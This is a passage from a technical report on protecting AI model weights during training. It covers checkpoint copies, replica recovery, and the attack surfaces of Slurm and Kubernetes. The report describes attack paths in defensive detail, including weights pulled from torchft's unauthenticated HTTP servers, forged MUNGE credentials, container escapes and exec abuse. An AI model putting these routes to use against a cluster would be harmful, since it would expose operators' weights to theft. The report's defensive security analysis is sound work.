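Erasure codes can reach this minimum. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes REFT, a system that spreads parity across the nodes' host memory as a RAID 5 array spreads it across disks. But if every accelerator is at one site, the run needs the equivalent of a complete copy somewhere else to survive losing that site.

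A backup only has to return the same bytes, so it can be encrypted as long as the run can still get the key. The key must also survive the failure, but keeping a 32-byte key safe in two places is far easier than guarding terabytes of data.

Of the 219 copies in the Llama 3 example, the staging copy and the 80 stored checkpoints exist to protect the run. All 81 could be encrypted if the software encrypted the state before it left the accelerators. This wouldn't work for the exports or the evaluation server, because nobody can evaluate a model without readable weights.

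### Could a run recompute its state instead?

The argument depends on the run needing to get its state back quickly. An operator who could wait would need to store almost nothing, because the weights can be recomputed from the code, the initial random seed and the training data in a fixed order. A thief who stole the seed and the data order would have to repeat the whole training run to get the weights, but so would the operator after each failure. Llama 3's run had 419 unplanned interruptions, and if failures come at random, the chance of finishing such a run without one is about e⁻⁴¹⁹. Recomputing is therefore practical only for the short stretch of training since the last saved state.

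Exact recomputation is also hard. It requires the same batches, random numbers, starting state and settings, as well as deterministic execution (Kim, Kim and Kim, *Leto*, 2026). Saving the inputs is easy. NVIDIA's training software saves the state of its random-number generators by default, and Salpekar and colleagues' system saves the position in the data after every step. Determinism is harder, because accelerators may add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), stable runs with the same seed and settings still differed in loss by up to about 0.02 nats. Salpekar and colleagues got identical checkpoints from repeated tests on single servers, but only after turning off some optimizations.

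When a run repeats ten minutes of work from a saved state, the result may differ slightly, but this hardly matters because the new result should be just as good. Such differences would matter if a list of seeds were the only record of weeks of training.

Zeroth-order fine-tuning, which has no backward pass, makes such a list practical. It moves all the weights a small distance ε along a random direction z, measures the loss, and then does the same in the opposite direction. It divides the difference between the two losses by 2ε to get g, then subtracts η·g·z from the weights, where η is the learning rate. A random seed generates z, so the seed and a few numbers describe the entire update. In *ZOCHECK*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) log a few tens of bytes per step and rebuild the weights bit for bit.

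Replaying the log takes longer as training goes on, so the system saves time by keeping two more plaintext copies, an up-to-date replica and a snapshot buffer in host memory. The log is also sensitive, because fine-tuning often starts from a public model, and anyone with that model and the log could rebuild the fine-tuned weights. At 50 bytes per step, the log for 20,000 steps would be a megabyte, which is much easier to smuggle out than a checkpoint.

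A run can also avoid the lower bound by accepting an approximate recovery. *All is Not Lost* (2025) replaces a lost pipeline stage with a weighted average of the stages on either side, so it needs no stored copy. This works poorly for the first and last stages unless training has prepared their neighbours to stand in for them. The method might suit small runs on unreliable machines, but a company with a very expensive run would probably want to recover its exact weights.

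### Copying state from a healthy replica

Data-parallel replicas contain the same weights, so a replacement node can copy what it needs from a healthy replica. Google did this for its first Gemini models. Its report, *Gemini* (2023), credits redundant in-memory copies with raising goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, from 85% to 97% for the largest job.

*Tenplex* (2023) tested a job with two model replicas, each spread across eight accelerators. After losing four or eight accelerators, the job recovered from the surviving replica without repeating any steps. After losing 12, it had no complete replica left and had to load a stored checkpoint.

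A distributed optimizer splits a single copy of the main weights and optimizer state across the replicas, so if a node is lost, its part has no duplicate. AWS's *In-process recovery and checkpointless training* therefore requires at least two copies of the optimizer state. The extra copy takes accelerator memory roughly equal to the size of one checkpoint. Spread across Llama 3's cluster, that would be only about 0.3 GB for each 80 GB accelerator.

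If a failure interrupts the forward or backward pass, AWS's software returns to the start of the step and sends the current state to the replacement. If it interrupts the optimizer update, the healthy replicas finish the update before sending the result. Either way, the run loses at most part of a step. In *Checkpointless training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, Viswanathan reports recovery in under two minutes, compared with 15 to 30 minutes or more from stored checkpoints. AWS says in *Introducing checkpointless and elastic training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* that it trained its latest Nova models this way on tens of thousands of accelerators. The name "checkpointless" is an exaggeration, because the software still loads a stored checkpoint if recovery from a replica fails, and according to AWS's table of failure types, the whole job must restart when a node fails permanently.

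Meta's system goes further and lets the healthy replicas keep training. Suppose a repaired replica is ready to rejoin at step 100. It fetches the state from the end of step 99 while the others compute their gradients, then contributes a gradient of zero. Every replica applies the same combined gradient to the same starting state, so they all finish step 100 with identical weights. In a test on 98,000 accelerators, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3. With a failure every 18 minutes, the share of time spent training rose from 44% to 80%.

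Each replica in this design must hold the complete training state. Salpekar and colleagues settled on 10 to 20 replicas, each with a full-precision copy, whereas Llama 3's run had one copy in total. This took so much memory that they added a way to move optimizer state into host memory. The gain in speed is large, but the design moves further from the minimum number of copies.

### Keeping checkpoints in memory

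Instead of relying on replicas, a run can save each node's checkpoint in the host memory of other nodes. The best-known system for this is GEMINI, which is unrelated to Google's model. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2023) built it to avoid the slow link to shared storage. Writing one large model's checkpoint over a 20-gigabit link took 42 minutes, so a failure wasted 105 minutes on average even if the run saved continuously. The newest complete checkpoint was already 42 minutes old when its write finished. On average, the failure came 21 minutes later, halfway through the next write, and reading the checkpoint back took another 42 minutes.

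GEMINI can save a checkpoint at every training step. It keeps one copy in the node's own host memory and at least one in another node's, and recovers from shared storage only if those copies are lost. Recovery was more than 13 times faster than with earlier systems. *FFTrainer* (2025) cut the time to recover and load the state to 13–16 seconds, compared with 71–166 seconds for GEMINI.

The risk of losing a checkpoint depends on which nodes hold the copies. Suppose 2,048 nodes form pairs, and each node stores its partner's checkpoint as well as its own. If two random nodes fail together, the chance that they are partners is 1 in 2,047. If each node instead copies its checkpoint to the next node in a ring, the failure of any two adjacent nodes destroys a checkpoint, and the chance doubles. GEMINI uses groups, such as these pairs, where it can, and Wang and colleagues proved that its placement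 is optimal when the number of nodes is a multiple of the number of copies.

Wang and colleagues measured no slowdown in training, but this may not hold everywhere. On eight accelerators, *FailBench* found that in-memory replication increased training time by 3.7% to 176%, depending on how the job divided the model. Those tests were too small to predict the slowdown in a large run.

*Checkmate* (2025) maintains a backup of the model without copying the training state. The network duplicates the gradients and sends them to a separate cluster of ordinary processors, which keeps its own copy of the model current by applying the same optimizer updates. For Llama 3, *Checkmate* estimates that this would reduce wasted accelerator time from over 300,000 hours to 4,367 but require 166,000 server hours. Over 54 days, that is about 128 servers, all of which would hold plaintext weights while serving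 only as a backup.

Some failures don't require another node. At ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs. In *Leto*, a separate process owns the accelerator memory that holds the model, so the memory survives when the training program crashes. A standby program then takes over without loading a checkpoint. Leto also keeps parity data in host memory to repair damaged pages of accelerator memory. In one example, 14.1 GiB of model state per accelerator needs 256 MiB of parity, less than 2%, to survive 16 damaged pages in each memory chip. Recovery was 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than with the best checkpointing systems tested. This method stays close to the lower bound, but it adds two processes for every training process, and both can access the weights. If the hardware is lost, Leto needs an ordinary checkpoint.

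### Saving only after something fails

Just-in-time checkpointing saves state for crash recovery only after a failure. Gupta, Krishnan and colleagues proposed it in *Just-In-Time Checkpointing* (2024) to avoid the overhead of regular saves. Venkataraman lists the steps in *Just-in-Time Checkpointing* (2025). Each process watches for a gradient exchange that hangs, the healthy processes save their state, and the job restarts from what they saved. A run like Llama 3's would write about 419 checkpoints this way instead of about 5,800.

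This can work after a sudden crash because the other replicas still have the state, so it needs the same redundancy as replica recovery, including a second copy of the optimizer state. *FailBench* tested a different version, which needs advance warning and so can't protect against a sudden crash.

A save that starts after one failure is vulnerable to a second. Huawei's software writes a "dying gasp" checkpoint directly to persistent storage, but according to Huawei's documentation, the save fails if another fault occurs before it finishes. Faults that share a cause, such as overheating in one rack, can easily occur close together.

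### Which failures still need stored checkpoints?

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, keep checkpoints in the node's own memory, a neighbour's memory and remote storage. The neighbour is in the same rack, which makes copying fast, but a rack failure can destroy both copies in memory, and the run then has to recover from remote storage. In tests on 16 accelerators with models of up to 40 billion weights, TierCheck recovered 3.6 to 6.9 times faster than earlier systems after software failures and 1.3 to 2.5 times faster after rack failures.

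It deletes old copies from memory only after the next full checkpoint has safely reached storage. This protects the run if a failure interrupts a save, but it can temporarily require as many as six complete copies, with two generations in each of three places.

All the methods in the table survive a crash of the training program.

| Method | Survives loss of a node | Survives loss of a rack | Survives a site-wide power cut |
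|---|---|---|---|
| Leto | No | No | No |
| GEMINI's copies in memory | Yes | If a copy is in another rack | No |
| Replica recovery | Yes | If a complete replica remains | No |
| Just-in-time saving | Yes | If a complete replica remains | No |
| TierCheck | Yes | Yes, from storage | Yes, from storage |
| Ordinary stored checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Han and colleagues rate Meta's system lower and say that it needs a slow fetch from remote storage after a rack failure. That seems too harsh, because Meta places each replica within one zone or building and spreads the replicas over several buildings, so losing a rack should stop only one replica.

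A site-wide power cut erases accelerator and host memory, so the run needs a copy on storage that keeps data without power, such as the nodes' own drives. A fire or flood could destroy those drives too, so surviving one requires a copy at another site. Meta still keeps checkpoints in storage for this kind of full restart, and AMD's *Fault tolerance and elastic training* calls checkpointing the foundation of all recovery.

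Silent errors, which Google expected to affect Gemini's training every week or two, are another reason to keep stored checkpoints. If a faulty chip corrupts the combined gradient, every replica applies the same bad update, and none of them has a clean state to copy.

A run can still write to storage much less often. If copies in memory covered every failure except one large one a month, and each save to storage paused training for 30 seconds, the Young–Daly interval would be about three and a half hours. The run would write about seven checkpoints a day to storage instead of 107, and would lose about 0.5% of its time to those saves and to repeating work after the large failures.

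### Saving fewer bytes

Differential checkpoints record only the changes since the last full checkpoint. For large tensors, TierCheck keeps the largest 1% of gradient values at each step, using 2 bytes for each value and 4 for its position. That averages 0.06 bytes per weight, or about 24 GB per step for a model the size of Llama 3. After a failure, the software loads the last full checkpoint and applies the saved gradients in order. Han and colleagues describe the result as equivalent to normal training apart from minor numerical differences. This claim needs better evidence for large models, because the method discards 99% of those gradient values and the paper tested final accuracy on a model with only 124 million weights.

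*Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (2025) reuses gradients that the training job has already compressed as the differences between full checkpoints. With a full checkpoint every 50 steps, the method cut recovery time by 80% compared with ordinary checkpointing. A faster version keeps the differences in memory, but it still has to reload from storage after a hardware failure.

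Layer-wise saving leaves out parts of the model that have barely changed. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds up how far each layer's weights have moved and saves the layer once the total passes a threshold. Most layers reach it about every 200 steps, and it also saves any layer that has gone 1,000 steps without a save. Recovery combines the latest saved version of each layer, even though these come from different steps. Layer-wise saving reduced the total size of the checkpoints by a factor of up to 22.6, and after a restart the loss differed from an uninterrupted run's by at most 0.54%.

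Storage always contains a complete set of layers with their optimizer state, and in the recovery tests a model assembled from them worked almost as well as the original. A thief could therefore use these files to assemble a working model, just as the operator can. Differential saving has the same problem, since the full checkpoint it builds on is in storage too. Both methods reduce traffic, but the same servers, accounts and programs can still reach a complete model.

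### Do these methods make theft harder?

Saving less often sends fewer complete models through shared storage, where they are easiest to steal, but cutting the number of plaintext checkpoints from 80 to two still leaves a thief with two good targets. The larger security benefit is probably that rare saves make strict protection practical. If encryption added five minutes to each background save, it would matter little to a run that saves every three and a half hours, but a run that saves every three minutes could not keep up.

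The drawback is that GEMINI puts more plaintext on the nodes, because it always keeps at least two complete copies in host memory. In Llama 3's layout, this wouldn't reduce the number of nodes a thief must control, since 16 nodes already provide all the 16-bit weights. But a flaw that exposes only host memory could then reveal weights at any time, not just during a save.

Copying a 4.86 TB checkpoint to another node at every step adds less than 5% to the 104 TB of 16-bit weights that Llama 3's accelerators already gather from one another in each step. The choice of network matters more than this extra traffic. In Meta's system, a healthy accelerator copies its state to host memory, and the recovering node fetches it over HTTP. This avoids slowing the accelerators' own network, but HTTP doesn't encrypt data. Unless something else encrypts the connection, the weights travel in plaintext over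 a network that might otherwise never carry them.

In torchft, PyTorch's library for replica recovery, each worker starts a small web server that offers its current state to other workers, according to PyTorch's *Source code for torchft.checkpointing.http_transport*. The server doesn't authenticate clients or encrypt its replies. A client has to name the right training step, but the error message for a wrong step gives the correct number. The server answers only during a recovery, so an attacker would have to wait for a failure or cause one. After the transfer, the copy stays in host memory until another transfer replaces it.

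An attacker on a single machine that could connect to these servers might therefore collect every shard of a replica without breaking into any of its nodes. The receiving side is also vulnerable. It turns off PyTorch's restricted loading mode, so a malicious server could send a file that runs code inside a training process.

torchft also depends on a coordinator that decides which replicas are members of the job. PyTorch's *Assumptions and Recommendations* describes it as a single point of failure. It has no need to read the weights, but someone who controlled it might be able to add a false replica and have a healthy one send it the model.

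The operator could fix these weaknesses in how torchft transfers the state without giving up replica recovery. Each node could prove its identity before receiving a shard, and the two nodes could encrypt the connection. AWS's software avoids one of the extra exposures by default, because it moves its in-memory checkpoint to host memory only if the operator turns that option on. A run could recover quickly from most failures with only one more full-precision plaintext copy than the minimum if it kept two copies of the optimizer state in the accelerators, authenticated the transfers between them, and saved an encrypted checkpoint to storage every few hours.

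## What can Slurm reach on the machines that hold the weights?

Slurm can start any program as any user on every node it manages, including the nodes that hold the weights. Scheduling requires much less power. To schedule a job, Slurm needs the number of nodes the job requires, a list of free nodes and the job's owner, but it never needs to open a checkpoint.

The extra power comes mainly from slurmd, a daemon (background program) that runs as root on every node. On an ordinary node, root can read the host memory of any process, including any checkpoints staged there. It can also switch to the user who owns the training job and do anything the job can do, such as fetch old checkpoints from storage.

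### The life of one job

An engineer usually submits a training job from a login node, a shared machine for preparing work. The command sends a request to slurmctld, Slurm's central controller. According to the *Job Launch Design Guide* from SchedMD, which developed Slurm, the request gives the number of nodes and processes and the numeric user ID. slurmctld checks that the user may run such a job, then either chooses nodes that are close together on the network or queues the job.

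Once the job has its nodes, its script runs the srun command to start the training program. srun first gets a credential from slurmctld, a signed message that lists the nodes the program may use. It sends this credential and the program's name to slurmd on the first node. That slurmd checks the signature and forwards the request to the other nodes.

On each node, slurmd then starts slurmstepd, which supervises the job there. slurmstepd starts as root and sets up the network and process tracking for the job. It then switches to the user's identity and starts the training program, but it can regain root privileges later. While the program runs, slurmstepd handles its printed output and records the resources it uses.

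When the job ends, slurmctld sends every slurmd a request to stop it. Each slurmd signals the remaining processes to exit, kills any that don't, and runs a clean-up script. An optional database daemon, slurmdbd, keeps a record of the job.

| Part of Slurm | Where it runs | Account | What it handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| slurmctld | Controller | Ordinary service account | Job requests, node states, credentials |
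| slurmd | Every training node | Root | Requests to start and stop programs |
| slurmstepd | Every node in a job | Root, then the job's user | The program's settings and printed output |
| slurmdbd | Database server | Ordinary service account | Who ran what, where and when |

Running slurmctld under an ordinary account protects the controller machine better than it protects the nodes. Someone who took over slurmctld could probably issue a valid credential for any user, and every slurmd would act on it.

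Slurm's data is also useful to an attacker. SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide* lists what Slurm can pass to an operator's scripts, including the job's user, working directory, output files, nodes and network switches. None of this contains weights, but the list of nodes, combined with some knowledge of how the job assigns pipeline stages, could help an attacker find the 16 nodes that together hold a full copy in a layout like Llama 3's, instead of breaking into nodes at random.

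### One key for the whole cluster

By default, Slurm's components use a separate program called MUNGE to check who sent each request. The sender's MUNGE daemon creates a credential containing the sender's user and group IDs and protects it with a secret key. The receiver's daemon checks the credential with the same key, so the controller, database server, login nodes and every training node need identical copies of it.

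Anyone who can read the key can create a credential in any user's name. SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* warns that users with root on a machine that holds the key could run jobs as root on the cluster.

This greatly weakens the protection that sharding provides. The minimum of 16 nodes applies only if the attacker has to break into each one separately. On a Slurm cluster, an attacker with root on one node gets the key, which could let them start programs on the other 15. Root on a login node, which holds no weights, would work just as well. Refusing all jobs from root wouldn't solve this, because Slurm lets a job's owner start further programs inside a running job. An attacker with a forged credential for that owner could start one next to the training program. The new program would normally appear in Slurm's records, but an operator could notice it only by comparing those records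 with what people had meant to run.

Slurm 23.11 added its own authentication method, auth/slurm, which removes the need for MUNGE. According to SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins*, it also requires all hosts to share one key, and it accepts only an algorithm that signs and checks with the same key. Its main advantage is that keys are easier to replace. Since version 24.05, an operator can list several keys with expiry dates and change them without restarting the whole cluster at once. That limits how long a stolen key works, but root on any node can read the new key too.

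### What recent flaws allowed

In February 2026, MUNGE's maintainer announced a flaw that could leak this key. Dunlap wrote in *CVE-2026-25506* (2026) that an attacker who could already run programs on a machine might extract the key from the MUNGE daemon's memory and then impersonate any user. The flaw affected versions 0.5 through 0.5.17. A researcher at the security company LEXFO found it during an audit, and Dunlap knew of no attacks that had used it.

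Wickberg (2026), who directs Slurm's development, told Slurm administrators in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)* to treat the MUNGE flaw like a local-root exploit, which lets an ordinary user of a machine become root. Clusters that used auth/slurm were not affected.

Dunlap advised administrators to schedule maintenance and replace their MUNGE keys after installing the fix. Wickberg recommended against replacing keys for anyone who had patched promptly, because a MUNGE key can't be changed safely while the cluster is running. Wickberg's advice is reasonable for most clusters, but a company that expects attacks from a state should probably follow Dunlap's. A state service might have found the flaw years earlier, and the patch doesn't disable a key that someone has already copied. A large run already stops for hardware failures several times a day, so one more planned stop would add little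 delay.

SchedMD announced the next group of fixes on its *slurm-announce* (2026) mailing list on 2 September 2026. They covered eight numbered flaws, starting with CVE-2026-65107. Customers with support contracts had heard about the flaws on 19 August and could ask for patches then.

Of the eight, a memory error in slurmstepd is probably the most worrying for the weights. *CVE-2026-65108*, a page in the security tracker of the Linux distribution Debian, describes it as a buffer overflow that an attacker can control while slurmstepd is running as root. Such errors sometimes let an attacker run code with the program's privileges, although neither notice mentions anyone doing so with this one.

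The table groups these flaws with earlier ones. Six date from December 2023, and SchedMD credits Ryan Hall of Meta's red team, a group that attacks systems to test them, with finding five of those. Wickberg announced another in 2025.

| Kind of flaw | When fixed | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of the shared key | February 2026 | Impersonate any user |
| Memory error in a root process | September 2026 | Possibly run code as root |
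| Weak checks on messages | December 2023 | Reuse root's credentials with slurmd, or alter messages |
| Wrong groups in file broadcast | December 2023, September 2026 | Open or write files that should be off limits |
| Wrong permissions in accounting | 2025, September 2026 | Make a user an administrator, or alter administrators' accounts |
| Unsafe database queries | December 2023, September 2026 | Run their own commands on the accounting database |
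| Unsafe container clean-up | September 2026 | Delete other files on the node |
| Crashes from malformed messages | December 2023, September 2026 | Stop a daemon, and in one case possibly run code |

Several kinds of flaw appear twice. The clearest example is in file broadcast, where both flaws let a user alter the list of groups that Slurm used to decide which files the user could access. SchedMD's *Security Policy* says that developers review the code for similar problems whenever someone reports a flaw. But a flaw closely related to the 2023 one still needed fixing in 2026, so the latest fixes may not have removed the last one.

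An operator can't infer from the record how many flaws remain. The number of reports depends heavily on who is looking, and one person found five of the six flaws from 2023. A year with few reports might mean that the code had improved or that nobody had examined it closely. The lack of known attacks is also weak evidence about a state intelligence service, which would try to leave no trace and would have little reason to use a valuable flaw on an ordinary university cluster.

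SchedMD usually tells customers about a flaw two weeks before it tells the public. NVIDIA says SchedMD has hundreds of customers, so an intelligence service that had infiltrated one of them could learn about a flaw before most clusters had a patch. An AI company should at least have a support contract, so that it learns of flaws as early as such an attacker would.

Public fixes can take longer still to reach a cluster. Debian fixed the slurmstepd flaw in its version 13 package while continuing to list the version 12 package as vulnerable. Operators also have good reason to be cautious about updates during a run. Garey (2025) announced a Slurm release that fixed two critical upgrade bugs, which had aborted older jobs and crashed slurmstepd. The release also repaired a node access control module that the previous version had broken. An operator who needs to patch quickly therefore needs a small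 cluster with the same software to test updates before installing them on the training cluster.

### Who maintains Slurm now?

NVIDIA bought SchedMD in December 2025 and now develops Slurm. NVIDIA has promised to keep Slurm open source and vendor-neutral. More than half of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers use Slurm, and so do developers of large AI models.

The operator of a cluster of NVIDIA accelerators already has to trust NVIDIA's driver and firmware with the weights, so the purchase doesn't add another company to trust. But it might give someone who could tamper with NVIDIA's software releases a second way to get root on the same nodes. The operator can reduce this risk by building Slurm from source code that its own staff have reviewed. Keeping up these reviews is a lot of work, because major versions come out every six months and maintenance releases roughly monthly (Jacobsen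 2026, *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update*).

### What an operator can narrow

The most useful change is probably to give a sensitive run its own Slurm cluster. With a separate key, a break-in on another team's login node wouldn't lead directly to the training nodes. Accounting has to be separate too. SchedMD's *Overview* explains that one slurmdbd can serve several clusters, and someone who gained administrator rights through a shared database might have power over both clusters. The main drawback is that other teams couldn't easily borrow idle nodes.

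The new cluster's login nodes need the same protection as its training nodes because both hold the same key. Only a few people should be able to use the login nodes, and none of them should have root in their daily work. Slurm doesn't stop users from logging in to a training node directly, but an optional module can block anyone who has no job on that node.

#### Plugins and scripts

SchedMD's overview lists 20 types of plugin, for tasks from measuring energy use to setting priorities between teams. A dedicated cluster with one main job needs few of the optional ones. Plugins run inside Slurm's programs, so a flaw in one that slurmd loads could give an attacker root. Sites can also add SPANK plugins, which insert code into slurmd and slurmstepd. SchedMD's security process doesn't cover third-party SPANK plugins. Slurm builds some plugins only if it finds the libraries they need, so an operator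 can leave these plugins out by keeping the libraries off the build machine.

Slurm runs prolog scripts before a job and epilog scripts after it. The main ones on each node normally run as root, so anyone who can edit them can probably control every node. They belong in a read-only system image, not on a shared filesystem. The task prolog runs as the job's user and can change the training program's environment variables. Those variables can determine which libraries the program loads, so this script needs the same protection.

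The epilog script is worth keeping, though, because it is a good place to clear leftover weights from accelerator memory. If it can't clear them and returns an error, Slurm stops sending jobs to that node.

#### File broadcast, remote control and containers

File broadcast, or sbcast, copies a file to all of a job's nodes. A run doesn't need it if the training program is already in the system image. But slurmd would presumably still accept broadcast requests, so fully blocking them might require a modified version of Slurm.

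The REST interface, which lets other software control Slurm over the network, is easier to remove because it runs as a separate daemon, slurmrestd. SchedMD's *REST API Details* says the interface has no protection against replayed messages or someone intercepting the connection, and belongs only on a trusted network. A run that people start from one login node doesn't need it. Operators who do need it should give the daemon its own account with no special permissions, as SchedMD's *REST API Quick Start Guide* recommends.

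Newer versions of Slurm can also publish measurements directly from slurmctld. Jacobsen describes authentication for this feature as optional, so an operator should either require authentication or turn the feature off. Otherwise, someone could easily use the monitoring system to learn about the cluster and its jobs.

Slurm can run jobs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. SchedMD's *Containers Guide* says these containers run as the user, without special privileges, and share the host's network. The lack of privileges limits what a program in the container can do to the node, but it doesn't hide the weights from root outside the container. If a training run doesn't otherwise need containers, its operators could leave Slurm's container support unconfigured.

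#### Does Slurm need root at all?

SchedMD's administrator guide says that slurmd must run as root because it starts and manages users' jobs. Much of this need comes from switching between users, so a cluster with only one user might be able to run slurmd without root. Slurm has a setting for the account slurmd runs under, but an operator would have to test this change carefully. The benefit would also be limited, because slurmd might still be able to read the training program's memory if both ran as the same user.

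A newer tool, Slurm Bridge, lets Slurm choose nodes for training jobs on a Kubernetes cluster without running slurmd or starting any other process on those nodes. Jacobsen explains that Slurm receives only a resource request, with no job script or environment. This is close to the minimum a scheduler needs, and it shows that choosing nodes doesn't require root on them. But something still has to start the training program, and here the kubelet, the Kubernetes daemon on each node, does so.

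## What can Kubernetes reach on the machines that hold the weights?

On an ordinary cluster, someone who controls the Kubernetes control plane (the services that manage the cluster) can usually get the weights from memory and from storage. Unless the operator has set rules against it, Kubernetes can start a program with root access on any node it manages, and its database often holds the credentials that open the checkpoints. Middleton (2025), an Intel engineer, points out in *Does Confidential Computing work with Containers?* that an attacker with this control "has remote code execution", the ability to run chosen code on other machines.

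### The life of one job

Kubernetes runs programs in pods. A pod is one or more containers that start together on the same node, and a large training job typically has one pod per node.

An engineer submits a description of the job to the API server, through which nearly all the other parts of Kubernetes communicate. The API server checks the engineer's permissions and saves the description in etcd, the cluster's database. A controller, a program that compares the desired state saved in the database with what is running, then creates a record for each pod. The scheduler assigns each pod to a node.

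On that node, the kubelet detects the new pod and prepares its storage using a storage driver. It then calls a container runtime, usually containerd, to start the containers, and containerd uses a smaller program, runc, for the last step. NVIDIA's device plugin reports to the kubelet which accelerators are free, and its Container Toolkit makes them available inside the container.

| Component | Where it runs | Root on training nodes? | How it could expose the weights |
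|---|---|---|---|
| API server | Control plane | No | Orders new pods, relays commands into running ones, reads stored credentials |
| etcd | Control plane | No | Stores credentials and the description of every pod |
| Scheduler and controllers | Control plane | No | Choose nodes and create pods |
| kubelet | Every node | Yes | Starts pods, mounts storage, runs commands in containers |
| containerd and runc | Every node | Yes | Create the containers |
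| Accelerator add-ons | Every accelerator node | Usually | Install drivers and give containers access to accelerators |
| Storage driver | Every node that mounts the storage | Usually | Mounts checkpoints, and may hold credentials for them |
| Monitoring and log agents | Every node | Often | Read the host's files and measurements |

The components in the first three rows don't need root on a training node because they can control what the kubelet does. The add-ons in the last three rows usually run in containers, but many of these containers are privileged, which gives them almost the same power as root on the host.

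NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs and updates the accelerator add-ons, and it needs permission to start privileged pods on every accelerator node. If its controller runs on a training node, anyone with root on that node can steal its credential and use it to start privileged pods on all the others. Cluster administrators can protect the credential by running the controller only on control-plane machines.

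### Where the storage credentials are

The Linux company Red Hat documents one common arrangement in *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2*. Kubeflow Trainer is an add-on that runs training jobs on Kubernetes and can save their checkpoints to an object store such as S3. The engineer enters an S3 key, and Kubernetes saves it as a secret, its standard type of record for passwords and keys. The software then gives the key to every training pod as an environment variable.

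The same key is therefore in etcd and on every node that runs the job. It must allow reading as well as writing, because the job downloads its latest checkpoint when it restarts. The software never deletes checkpoints from S3, so a thief with the key could fetch all the old ones unless someone had removed them.

Kubernetes doesn't encrypt secrets in etcd, its database, by default. Operators can turn encryption on, which protects the secrets if someone steals a database backup, but the API server still decrypts them for anyone with permission to read them. Permission to create pods is often enough too, because a new pod can use any secret in its namespace, a section of the cluster with its own permissions.

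Each kubelet has its own certificate, and with the usual settings it can read only the secrets of pods on its own node. This is much better than Slurm's single shared key, but it doesn't protect the checkpoints in this arrangement, because every node in the job needs the same S3 key. Short-lived credentials would help more, since a stolen one would soon expire.

The pods also leave plaintext on the nodes. Each pod saves its part of the checkpoint to a directory on the node's local disk and uploads it in the background. Assembling a checkpoint can take far more temporary space than its final size. In one of Red Hat's fine-tuning tests, a 1.6 GB checkpoint needed up to 68 GB. Kubernetes deletes the directory when the pod ends but doesn't necessarily erase the data from the disk.

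The same guide tells engineers to check disk use with the exec command, which runs a program inside a container. Anyone with exec permission for a training pod can also copy its checkpoint files and read its S3 key. A monitoring agent could report disk use without giving people that access.

### Containers and how programs escape from them

A container is a weaker boundary than a virtual machine because it shares the host's kernel. Middleton describes a running container as an ordinary Linux process. The kernel hides the rest of the system from that process and limits the resources it can use, but a flaw in the kernel, or in the programs that set up the container as root, can let the process escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program inside it would normally have to break through that kernel and then through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on the host.

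Container escapes are especially dangerous on nodes that run untrusted code next to the weights. In Yao and He's reinforcement learning job, for example, the model's own commands ran in containers on the inference nodes. In pretraining, an attack is more likely to start from an add-on. An attacker who had tampered with an unprivileged monitoring agent could use an escape to get root and read the training program's memory.

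In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266. While preparing a container, the toolkit ran a program as root on the host, and that program accepted settings from the container's image. A malicious image could make the program load the attacker's code, which gave the attacker root on the node. NVIDIA had fixed another container escape in the toolkit in September 2024, but the fix was incomplete.

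In November 2025, runc's maintainers fixed three flaws (CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881). Each could be used to make runc expose or write to sensitive kernel settings on the host while it was setting up a container's files. An attacker who could choose a container's image or configuration might escape the container or crash the node. User namespaces, which make root inside a container an unprivileged user outside it, block the worst of these attacks. Kubernetes supports them, but they are off unless a pod's configuration turns them on.

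Monitoring tools often have a permission called nodes/proxy, which lets them contact kubelets. In January 2026, the researcher Graham Helton showed that even with the read-only form of this permission, a tool that could connect to a kubelet could run commands in any container on that node without a container escape. The Kubernetes maintainers considered this intended behaviour, so operators can't rely on a patch and need to replace the permission with narrower ones, which newer versions offer.

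These cases suggest a few priorities for a training cluster:

- Give the run its own cluster, with no other teams' pods.
- Allow privileged pods only from a short list of reviewed add-ons.
- Accept only approved container images.
- Remove exec permission from daily use.

The third measure is stronger if each node enforces it without relying on the control plane. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a plugin that compares every image with a signed list before the container starts. On an ordinary node, root could still turn the plugin off.

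### Compared with Slurm

Kubernetes has more components than Slurm and more interfaces to attack, and a typical cluster adds software from several suppliers. But it gives each component and person a separate identity with fairly fine-grained permissions, whereas Slurm's components all share one key. Operators can also replace the container runtime, the scheduler or the storage driver without replacing the rest. A carefully configured Kubernetes cluster can probably contain a break-in better than Slurm can, but a default installation with many add-ons could easily be worse.

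Some clusters use both Slurm and Kubernetes. CoreWeave's SUNK, Nebius's Soperator and SchedMD's Slinky can run Slurm's daemons inside Kubernetes pods. Researchers can then keep using Slurm commands while Kubernetes manages the machines, but an attacker can start programs on the training nodes through either system. Slurm Bridge adds less risk because it runs no Slurm process on the nodes.

### Taking the control plane out of trust

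Confidential Containers is an open-source project that tries to let Kubernetes manage pods without being able to read their data. It builds on Kata Containers, which runs each pod in its own small virtual machine. An ordinary virtual machine protects the host from the pod, but the host can still read the pod's memory. Confidential Containers uses confidential computing to prevent that.

A pod starts in these steps:

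1. The control plane assigns the pod to a node as usual, and the kubelet asks containerd to start it.
2. Kata starts a virtual machine and attaches the accelerators. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and records a measurement of the software it booted.
3. Software inside the virtual machine downloads the container image, so the host never handles its contents in plaintext.
4. The virtual machine sends signed evidence about itself and its accelerators to a service called Trustee.
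5. Trustee compares the evidence with approved values and releases the keys only if they match.

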